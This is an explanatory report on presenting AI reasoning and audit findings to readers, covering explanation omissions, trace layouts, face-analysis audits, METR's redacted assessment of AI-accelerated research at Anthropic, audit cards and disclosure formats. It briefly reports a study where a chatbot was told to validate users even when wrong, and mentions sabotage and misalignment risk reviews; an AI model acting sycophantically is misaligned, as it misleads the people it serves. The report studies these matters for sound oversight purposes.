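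Omissions also seem to be the most common fault in real explanations. Park and colleagues found them in roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations they collected from six AI models. They acknowledge that readers in their experiment may have left some omissions unreported because the missing steps seemed too obvious to mention, not because they overlooked them. Moral judgements about pictures are also an unusual case, because readers cannot independently establish the right answer.

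These results matter for products that show summaries, because a summary leaves steps out on purpose. A reader can't tell whether a step is missing because the summary dropped it or because the model never took it. The woman buying paint could read "calculated the wall area and divided by the coverage per litre" and find nothing wrong, even though the model had never accounted for a second coat.

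Asking another AI model to check the reasoning only partly solves this. Park and colleagues tested a checker that found 31% of the omissions when asked to look for errors in general. It found 90% when asked specifically about missing steps, but it also wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations. That might suit a lawyer who will look into each warning, but most chatbot users would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

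Park and colleagues also tested tone by rewording the explanations to be hesitant ("might", "possibly"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that"). Readers reported an error 50% of the time with the hesitant wording, 47% with the neutral wording and 41% with the confident wording. These figures seem to include the sound explanations, since their average is much closer to the average of all four rows in the table above than to that of the three flawed ones. Some of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms. The researchers report that tone had the strongest effect on omissions, where readers had the least information to judge by. Confident wording seems to have made readers less watchful, even though their trust in the model hardly changed with tone.

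A company can remove "clearly" and "definitely" from its summaries without losing anything. But adding "might" to every sentence would be a mistake, because readers could no longer tell the doubtful steps from the solid ones.

### Clearer layouts

If raw traces are long and muddled, a better layout might make them more useful. Felder and colleagues built two layouts in which another AI model divides a DeepSeek-R1 trace into up to four phases, such as exploring a first solution and checking it, and summarizes each in one sentence. One layout presents the phases as blocks and the other as a timeline, and readers of either can click through to the original text.

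Eighteen people tried both layouts and the plain text, with a different problem for each format. They summarized the model's strategy better with the layouts, scoring a median of 1.5 out of 2, against 1.0 with plain text. Their typical error in estimating how much of the trace the model had spent checking its work fell from 14.6 percentage points to 0.3. However, the layouts displayed that share directly, so people only had to read it off. They found the task easier with the layouts, though not significantly faster. One participant compared the raw trace to "a book without chapters", and 17 of the 18 preferred one of the layouts to plain text.

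None of this made them better at judging the answer. With plain text, 17 of 18 people judged it correctly, compared with 17 and 16 with the two layouts. The problems were easy (one asked how many hair clips a girl had sold in two months), so there was almost no room for improvement. The experiment can't show whether a layout would help with a hard problem or a wrong answer. Felder and colleagues also don't claim that the trace reflects the model's actual computation. Their layouts give readers a clearer view of the text, but the text still has all the limits that Levy and colleagues and Du and colleagues found.

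Other experiments suggest that the format people prefer may not be the one that helps them most. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people compare six ways of presenting a model's reasoning, with errors inserted in some of the examples. People preferred formats that began with a plan or split the problem into smaller ones, but plain step-by-step text was better for finding errors. With the formats they preferred, people more often flagged correct reasoning as wrong. They also reported high trust and little willingness to check, possibly because a neat structure looks like evidence that somebody has already checked the reasoning.

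Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, designed a layout to help readers check a model's reasoning. Each step contains everything a reader needs to verify it, and clicking on a step shows which earlier ones it depends on. Readers can correct a mistake, and the model continues from that point. Users rated this more useful and easier to use than ordinary step-by-step text. The design is sensible because a reader can test one step without remembering the whole trace. But participants in experiments by Felder and colleagues and by Lim and colleagues also liked formats that didn't improve their judgement, so high ratings alone don't show that the layout works. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) makes the same point, citing earlier research in which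 highlighting parts of a trace helped people recognise right answers but could also make wrong ones more persuasive.

### What to show, and to whom

No format did best at everything, so the choice depends on who is reading and what a mistake would cost.

| Reader and purpose | What to show first | What to leave out or put behind a link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone who can check the answer directly, for example by running the code | The answer and a quick way to check it | The trace |
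| Someone who can't check it, when a mistake would be cheap | The answer and the assumptions it depends on | The trace and any long justification |
| Someone who can't check it, when a mistake would be serious | Specific arguments for and against, and a source or person to consult | One-sided explanations |
| A student who wants to learn the method | A worked solution written for teaching | The trace, with its false starts |
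| A developer or auditor investigating the model's behaviour | The full trace, and the means to rerun the model | Nothing |

The second row covers most everyday questions. Nobody in these experiments tested a list of assumptions, but it addresses the weakness that Park and colleagues found, because it puts on the page what the reader would otherwise have to notice was missing. The answer about paint could read:

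> You need about 4.5 litres for one coat, or 9 litres for two. This assumes a litre covers 10 square metres, which you can check on the tin. The estimate doesn't subtract the area of doors and windows.

This takes about ten seconds to read, and the reader doesn't have to trust the model's account of itself. She knows whether she wants two coats, and she can find the rest on the tin.

Where a mistake would be serious, the case against has to be specific enough to check. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether she can leave her flat with one month's notice. "Leases vary and this answer may be wrong" would apply to any question about any lease. The following gives her something to do:

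> Yes, clause 14 of your lease probably lets you leave with one month's notice. This might be wrong because that clause applies only after the first six months, and your lease is dated four months ago. If you have no earlier agreement for the same flat, you may have to wait. You could check with the landlord or a tenants' advice service before you give notice.

She can read clause 14 and look at the date. If the chatbot finds no specific reason for doubt, it should state what it checked instead of inventing a weak objection, because invented objections would lead people to reject good answers. The chatbot could also show the evidence behind its doubt. In one version of the fact-checking tool tested in *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants saw which pieces of evidence had most affected the AI's certainty, not just a defence of its verdict.

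A company that displays reasoning should also label it accurately. "Summary of the model's reasoning, written by another model" is short enough to fit above the text. If a model wrote the explanation after the answer, the company should disclose that too, since participants in Palod and colleagues' study found this kind of text the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. A heading such as "How I worked this out" would encourage readers to mistake the explanation for the reasoning that produced the answer.

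Auditors and developers need the raw text of a model's reasoning because a summary may omit the sentence they are looking for. But they shouldn't rely on it alone. A customer's nationality, for example, may have affected the answer even if the trace never mentions it. To check, an auditor can change only the nationality and run the model enough times to see whether the answers differ. Auditors can use the trace to help choose which details to change.

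## Turning an audit finding into a decision

An auditor who discovers that a customer's nationality changes a model's answers usually can't change the model. Someone at the company has to do that, or a buyer or regulator has to insist on it. Auditors therefore often need to persuade the organisation they criticise, which may find it easier to dispute the audit's method than to fix the fault.

### Face analysis before and after a public audit

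The best-known evidence that an audit can change products comes from two audits of software that guesses whether a face is male or female. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese supplier Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They told the companies the results before publishing them. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding Amazon and Kairos.

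| Errors for darker-skinned women | Named in the first audit? | 2017 | 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

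The study's design can't establish that companies named in an audit improve more than companies that aren't, though people often cite the result as proof. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so Amazon's error rate might have halved by the time of the second test or stayed the same. The researchers could compare all five companies only in August 2018, when IBM's error rate was closer to Kairos's than to Microsoft's.

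There are other reasons to be cautious about crediting the audit. The researchers didn't pick the named companies at random, and Microsoft and IBM both had large research departments that might have improved the software anyway. The companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used and could have tuned their products to them. The large gains for darker-skinned women are weak evidence that the audit directed the work, because that group also had the most room to improve. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned men, whom the audit had emphasised less, fell by about the same proportion, from 6.0% to 0.3%, as one would expect if the software had improved in general.

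The companies' own behaviour is stronger evidence, because at least one of them responded to the audit. IBM answered the researchers in writing and gave them results for its new version. According to IBM, that version got about 3.5% of darker-skinned women wrong in a test on similar photographs. Raji and Buolamwini's figure was 17%. Differences in the photographs or settings may explain some of the gap, but a customer who had only IBM's reply would have thought the problem nearly solved.

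Publicity didn't have the same effect on everyone. When Raji and Buolamwini named Amazon in 2019, the company publicly disputed their method.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Buolamwini and Gebru could buy access to the products they tested, but an auditor who wants to know how fast an AI company's unreleased models are improving needs the company's help and has to accept some of its terms.

The research group METR obtained that help from Anthropic in 2026. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, staff numbers, and forecasts for a future model, but it could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast,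 Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure near 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them.

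The main evidence that METR could publish is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had climbed this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers uncertainty in the models' scores but not the choices made in the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers. METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

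The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes Anthropic as developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". It omits the finding's range and its restriction to well-specified tasks. Another figure from the same assessment would be even easier to misuse. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and people who set up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for computers to run them.

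### Whether "about twice" crosses a line

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI doing that research.

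In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that it gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. According to Brinsa, it also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

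METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This narrow criticism concerns how Anthropic described its position. Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so readers of the public report needed to know that Anthropic was close to the threshold and unsure whether its models had crossed it.

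METR's November estimate doesn't settle the matter either, because it measures something slightly different from the policy. METR compared the present pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace from before AI mattered. If that earlier pace was 20% above METR's average, then 1.9 times the average is only about 1.6 times the pace in the policy. The policy also concerns overall progress, while METR's evidence is strongest for tasks with clear answers. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, read both documents and concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed the policy's line. An auditor can spare readers this conversion by stating the finding in the terms of the decision it bears on, as well as in the terms that best suit the data.

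### Who responded, and what they credited

On November 10 two organisations published statements that fit METR's findings.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster among them who expected it soonest had given only even odds of its arriving before 2029. They say they changed their minds mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. METR had published an estimate of this kind five days earlier.

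Anthropic announced the same day, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It is harder to credit METR with this announcement. Anthropic based it on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and said it did not rest on observations of current models. Cotra also reports that an earlier version of the filing, from the week METR published, already included a warning that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR had by then spent nearly three months at Anthropic's offices, so its questions may have influenced Anthropic before anything became public, but it is impossible to tell from the dates whether they did.

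Some readers hardly changed their views, including Mowshowitz (2026), who wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself) that he was surprised others were surprised. Anthropic had already given an estimate of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks earlier, and about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model. If he is right, much of the finding was already available to anyone who had read the cards closely. METR added data on unreleased models, which made a one-off jump look less likely than a lasting change of pace. It also covered the subject in a separate document under an outsider's name.

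### When the auditor can't show its best evidence

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

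The redactions affect some conclusions much more than others. Readers can examine the benchmark index and argue about the 1.9, but they can't do the same for the 80%, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind another of METR's worrying conclusions, that there is no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further. A reader who doubts either conclusion can't check the reasoning for mistakes or suggest another explanation for the data. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

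How much to rely on the finding then depends on what readers know about METR. It took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the models, mostly for analysing data. It disclosed that the team was not unanimous. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and a conclusion that goes against an auditor's expectations is somewhat easier to believe. But METR needs Anthropic's goodwill for its next assessment, which gives it a reason to soften its findings. It also has a reason to report alarming ones. According to METR's *Updates*, it recently raised commitments of about $71 million for work that includes tracking recursive self-improvement, and that work looks more urgent when the findings are alarming. Neither interest shows that METR got anything wrong, and readers can weigh them only because METR disclosed them.

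The amount of redaction does not measure how bad an audit is. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 using benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days of access to the model. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. The November assessment drew on far more than either, so Anthropic had far more to withhold.

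A more useful thing to know is whether the auditor thought the redactions were justified. The answer has varied from one METR review to the next:

- For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its staff read redacted and unredacted drafts and commented on the redactions.
- Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on evidence that it did not publish. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the group states that it did not consider whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.
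- In November it recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it.

According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic on November 27 to provide METR's full assessment or explain each redaction within a week. The company's head of UK and Ireland replied on the last day, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not provide the missing material. She gave one commercial reason for all the redactions and accepted that they make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

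Byrne replied the same day. In his letter (Byrne 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*), he accepts that there is a case for not publishing sensitive material and asks for a confidential copy by December 11. This is a reasonable way to narrow the dispute, since Anthropic's argument about helping rival developers applies much less to a committee that keeps the document to itself. The committee couldn't publish what it read and might need expert help to understand it, but the public would have a second opinion on the evidence from people who don't depend on Anthropic for access. Mowshowitz would go further and have the US Congress subpoena the company.

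### What an audit card would add

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard list, under six headings, of facts that auditors should report about their own work. METR's November assessment covers most of the list.

| Heading | What METR disclosed |
| --- | --- |
| Who the auditors are | METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people |
| What they evaluated | The pace of improvement on well-specified tasks at one company, as of October 2026 |
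| How | A benchmark index, internal data and about 15 interviews, combined by judgement |
| Access and resources | Eleven weeks, with scores for unreleased models but no use of them; Anthropic could decline requests |
| Integrity (how the auditor was chosen and paid, and any conflicts of interest) | No payment, free use of models, Anthropic's right to redact |
| Review and communication | An executive summary and a table of what METR could and couldn't discuss |

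Under each heading, auditors would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The same facts could go in a section of a system card, since Staufer and colleagues don't insist on a separate document.

A review of 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, found that 18 acknowledged at least some limitations. Only seven specified the auditors' access or resources, such as time and computing power, and only three covered conflicts of interest, contracts or how the organisation chose its auditors. Even those three mostly described arrangements with people hired to take the same tests as the AI, not with the evaluators. None described what would make its findings out of date, which is a serious omission because a company may replace the model within weeks.

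Seven of the 20 reports came from outside bodies, including METR and the UK's AI Safety Institute. They scored hardly better than the 13 that developers wrote about their own models, which would not be expected to say much about choosing an outside auditor. Three of the seven described access or resources, and none covered how the auditor was chosen, conflicts of interest or contracts. Staufer and colleagues scored how fully each report described these matters, not the quality of the testing. The sample is also old. METR's 2026 reports open by stating Anthropic's rights over the text, which suggests that at least one auditor has become more forthcoming.

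Governments and companies have not asked for much of this. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight called for reporting on the integrity of the process and two on access and resources.

An audit card helps a reader decide how far to believe a finding, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to act on it. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts, who thought that other auditors use evaluation reports more than policymakers do, because policymakers lack the time and technical background. Better audit documentation won't change that unless somebody also sends the policymaker the one finding that concerns her.

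### A police audit that needed no answer

In 2019 an audit failed to change the decision it was about, although the auditors had good access and published their evidence. London's Metropolitan Police had been testing live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. The force let two researchers from the University of Essex, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, observe six of its trials. In their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, they counted 42 matches and could confirm that eight, or 19%, were correct. They also thought a court might well find the trials unlawful.

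The force complained of the report's "negative and unbalanced tone" and preferred its own figure of about one error in 1,000, calculated by dividing the number of false matches by the number of people the cameras had scanned. Both calculations can be right, but a person whom officers have just stopped needs the report's figure, because it shows how often a match is the right person. Nothing required the force to explain its preference or to list which of the researchers' criticisms it accepted. In January 2020 it announced that it would begin using the system in regular operations.

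Fussey and Murray gave readers far more to check than METR could, but got less of an answer from the police force they had studied. Evidence that outsiders can verify doesn't guarantee a reply from the people responsible. The police also didn't face the commercial pressure that Microsoft and IBM did, because passers-by can't switch to another force.

A lawsuit later compelled a police force to answer, which the report could not do. A man sued another force, South Wales Police, after it scanned his face. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

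### Who must answer, by when, and who checks

Accident investigators have a better way to get a decision on their findings. When the US National Transportation Safety Board sends a safety recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department must by law reply in writing within 90 days. It must state whether it will carry out the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and explain any refusal. The board publishes the exchange, judges whether the reply is acceptable, and tracks the recommendation until closing it.

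Audits of AI could work the same way with four conditions.

An audit finding should be addressed by name to the person or office with the authority to make the change it calls for. New York's bias audits of hiring tools, by contrast, go on a website and are addressed to nobody in particular.

Without a duty to reply to each finding, the recipient of an audit can answer some other point. An exchange in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) shows how easily this happens even when a reply is compulsory. On November 30 an MP asked the Foreign Secretary whether he had had discussions with the US government about what the MP described as Anthropic's decision to pause its next model, and about proposals for powers to halt AI development. Three days later the minister described regular contact with the United States on AI and a recent meeting of G7 foreign ministers, but did not say whether anyone had raised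 either subject. A form with the options "accept", "accept in part" and "reject" for each finding, and a box for reasons, makes this kind of reply harder to write.

A deadline should fall before the decision that the finding could affect, such as the next release or a contract renewal. Byrne set a one-week deadline and got a refusal, but it came early enough for him to send a narrower request that afternoon.

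Someone other than the company that received the finding should repeat the test later, because IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% where the auditors measured 17%. The auditor should budget for this second test at the start and have the company agree to provide the access needed to run it.

Voluntary agreements can include all four. An October 2025 entry in METR's list of publications records both its recommendations on how OpenAI tested the gpt-oss models and OpenAI's follow-up. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Among other faults, Anthropic had used a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report and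 promised a further review if anything in the revision materially changed its opinion.

Companies will find it easier to correct a survey count than to slow their research, so auditors should expect quicker results from small, specific findings. They can often break a large concern into several of these. METR's criticism of the August risk report could have gone to Anthropic in this form (the facts are METR's and Anthropic's, but the request and the dates are invented):

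> To Anthropic's responsible scaling officer: Your public report puts the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". One of your own indicators gives 1.97, and you accept in your private report that the true figure may be above 2. We recommend changing the public text to "roughly 2, and possibly more", and stating what you will do if you can't tell whether you have crossed the threshold. We ask you to tell us by November 30 whether you accept each recommendation and, if not, why. We will publish your reply in full, and recalculate the indicator from your data when you publish your next risk report.

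The officer could answer this in an afternoon. The second recommendation would probably matter more than the first, because the threshold is likely to fall within the next estimate's range too.

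## Choosing a format and testing it on readers

If Anthropic replaced "not yet by a factor of 2" with "roughly 2, and possibly more", its risk report would be more accurate, but nobody would know whether readers understood it differently. To find out, someone has to show each version to a different group of readers and compare what they understand and do. Researchers have spent more than 20 years studying how people respond to disclosures about software licences, medicines and restaurants. Some format changes helped a great deal, while others only made people feel better informed.

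### Licence terms that almost nobody opened

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

In a working paper on a smaller sample, Bakos and colleagues (2009) explain that they used data from a research panel whose members had installed a program that recorded every page they visited and how long they stayed. The researchers counted anyone who kept a licence on screen for more than a second as a reader, which must include some accidental clicks. They left out companies that made buyers click "I agree" at the checkout, so the figure measures how many people look at terms when nothing forces them to.

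Some economists and judges had argued that it doesn't matter if most buyers skip the terms, because a careful minority will shop elsewhere and force sellers to treat everyone well. In one theoretical example, a third of buyers had to be well informed for this to work. Bakos and colleagues found that the actual share was far smaller. They estimated that a seller would lose less by driving away every buyer who read the terms than by adding one term in buyers' favour, on maintenance and support.

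Marotta-Wurgler found in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* that making a licence more prominent had little effect on how many shoppers read it. Those who read it were just as likely to buy when the terms were one-sided.

A company that links to a system card from the foot of a chatbot's home page should expect similarly few casual users to open it. But the result probably doesn't apply to business customers. The median price of a retailer's main product in the working paper's sample was $64, and a purchasing officer considering a $500,000 contract has far more to lose. A careful minority of customers may also have more influence over an AI company than over a retailer, because one large customer can be worth thousands of small ones.

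### Drug facts boxes

When people do open a document, its content and layout can matter a great deal. In *The Drug Facts Box*, Schwartz and Woloshin (2013) describe a one-page table they designed for prescription medicines. Each table covers one use of a drug and gives the share of patients who got better and the share who had each side effect, with and without the drug.

With their colleague Gilbert Welch, they tested the boxes in two national randomised trials, described in Wiencke's *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*. In one, 231 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, with invented names but real data. 109 of them also saw the boxes, while the other 122 saw the usual small print about risks. With the boxes, 70% recognised that one drug was a lot more effective, compared with 8% of the others. In the other trial, on drugs for heart disease, 72% of people with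 boxes correctly identified how much one drug reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of people without. Among those without boxes, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

The boxes improved people's choices less than their knowledge. In the heartburn trial, 68% of people with boxes chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those without, a gain of 37 percentage points. The gain in knowing how the drugs compared was 62 points. Some people without boxes evidently picked the better drug without knowing how much better it was. Testing only knowledge can therefore overstate how much a disclosure improves decisions.

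In a later trial with 2,944 people, Schwartz and Woloshin added a short explanation that a drug can lower cholesterol without preventing heart attacks. The share who chose the drug known to prevent heart attacks rose from 59% to 71%. Many AI benchmark scores are like cholesterol levels because buyers care about them only as a sign of something else. A sentence such as "We haven't tested whether a higher score here means fewer mistakes in real customer emails" might help buyers in the same way.

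In these trials, people without boxes had no figures on how well the drugs worked, so the results don't show that tables are better than text. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, gave 2,305 people in the UK identical information as either a table or text, about antibiotics for ear infections or flu vaccines for older adults. People with the table answered 79.6% of 12 questions correctly, compared with 69.7% for people with the text, a difference of about one question each. The table helped people at every level of education, but it made no difference to how well informed they felt or whether they would recommend the treatment. About six weeks later, without the information in front of them, the two groups remembered 30% and 28% of the answers. Readers who will make a decision weeks later should therefore have the figures in front of them again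 when they decide.

Shortening a document can achieve even less if the short version leaves out the numbers. In *Public Understanding of Risk and Benefit of Mifepristone*, Krishnamurti, White and colleagues (2025) compared three documents about mifepristone, a drug used in abortion and miscarriage care. The 311 participants saw the manufacturer's leaflet of several pages, a one-page sheet in the FDA's proposed format, or the same sheet with numbers for risks and benefits.

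| | Manufacturer's leaflet | One-page sheet | One-page sheet with figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How easy readers found it (out of 5) | 3.63 | 4.21 | 4.25 |
| Correct answers on general points (out of 7) | 5.50 | 5.40 | 6.34 |
| Correct answers on the size of risks and benefits (out of 3) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 2.74 |

Readers found the shorter sheet more pleasant to read but understood it no better. They couldn't answer questions about figures it didn't contain. Adding figures also helped people answer the general questions, even though all three documents contained the answers.

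### A facts box for an AI model

The most useful part of the drug facts box for AI may be the column for people who didn't take the drug. Model cards usually report how a model performs, sometimes beside other models, but a buyer may also be deciding whether to use one at all. The author of model A, the filter for abusive comments, could add this table for news sites (the figures are invented):

| Of every 1,000 comments readers send | No filter | Model A, deleting automatically |
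| --- | --- | --- |
| Abusive comments that appear on the site (of 50) | 50 | 10 |
| Acceptable comments lost (of 950) | 0 | 63 |
| Acceptable comments about disability lost (of 48) | 0 | 9 |

An editor can see that the filter would remove 40 abusive comments and 63 acceptable ones. The author should state separately how many comments were in the test. About 8% of the people who left remarks for Brick and colleagues wrote about sample size, and many of them thought "out of 100" meant that the researchers had studied only 100 patients.

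Drug makers have an advantage because the FDA has usually reviewed at least two large trials with a comparison group before anyone writes a box. An AI company may have only its own tests, but it could still publish a box for each of a model's main uses. A box can also report that a product doesn't work. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* reproduces a box for the drug aducanumab stating that two main trials together showed no meaningful improvement over a placebo. The figures for brain swelling and bleeding appear on the same page.

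### Restaurant grades and a disputed fall in illness

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began issuing hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. It had voted for the grades a month earlier in response to a television report on dirty kitchens. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection records with restaurants' tax data and hospital admissions across California from 1996 to 1998. They concluded that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5% and cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Restaurants with an A also took in 5% more revenue than those with a B, whereas hygiene scores had not affected revenue before customers could see them.

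The fall in illness that supporters of disclosure often cite may have had another cause. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) point out in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began. They found the same "effect" when they applied the same analysis to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading. In a summary of their working paper, Ho and colleagues add that a few outbreaks account for most of the hospital admissions, so a quiet year can easily look like a successful policy in a short study.

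In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. They wrote that illness in Los Angeles had fallen clearly compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but the end of a regional outbreak would be a simpler explanation. Ho and colleagues haven't shown that grades are useless, since their own improved methods could miss a substantial effect. Their criticism also concerns illness, so the evidence that customers responded to the grades may still hold.

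Other research supports the idea that diners respond to hygiene scores. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, found that posting the scores on Yelp reduced customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with other restaurants. An alert shown only for restaurants with poor scores reduced it by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert also became less likely to get another.

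An AI company could copy the alert by showing a customer a message only when she selects a use on which the model did badly. Copying the letter grade would be harder because county inspectors visit every restaurant and apply one scale, while AI companies mostly choose and run their own tests. Even public inspectors can become too generous, and a grade that nearly everything receives doesn't help anyone choose. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, found widespread grade inflation in San Diego.

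### Warnings shown to chatbot users

The closest experiment on AI gives a discouraging result. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat each person's behaviour as reasonable. Some people saw no label, and others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation:

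- a statement that the chatbot was AI, not human
- a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
- the same warning, with a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust. But they didn't reliably make people less sure that they were in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit of up to a 0.2 standard deviation fall in people's belief that they were in the right.

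Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that people accept a general warning but think it applies to others. The banners also gave users no action to take. An instruction such as "Ask the chatbot to argue the other person's side" might work better, though somebody would have to test it. If no wording works, the company should change the chatbot, for example by having it ask questions before it takes sides.

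Short labels for comparing AI systems can also be misread. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), one participant called a set of prototype labels "informative at a glance". But participants often found the ratings confusing, especially those for robustness and accuracy, and they disagreed about who the labels were for.

### Why ratings of usefulness are a poor substitute

Asking readers whether a disclosure was useful is a risky way to test it, although asking is easy and the answers are usually encouraging. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) show why in *Safety Nudges*. They built a browser extension that has a second AI model check each chatbot answer for problems such as overconfidence or invented facts. The extension recorded these problems for one week without showing them to the 45 participants, and displayed them for another week.

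Afterwards, 43 of the 45 participants agreed that the tool was useful, and 44 said it had made them more aware of possible harms. The researchers also had logs of their conversations. In the week without visible warnings, participants questioned or checked 8.7% of the flagged answers in their next message. With visible warnings they did so for 10.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some may have checked answers on other websites, which the logs wouldn't record. Still, a company that had collected only the ratings would have concluded that the tool worked.

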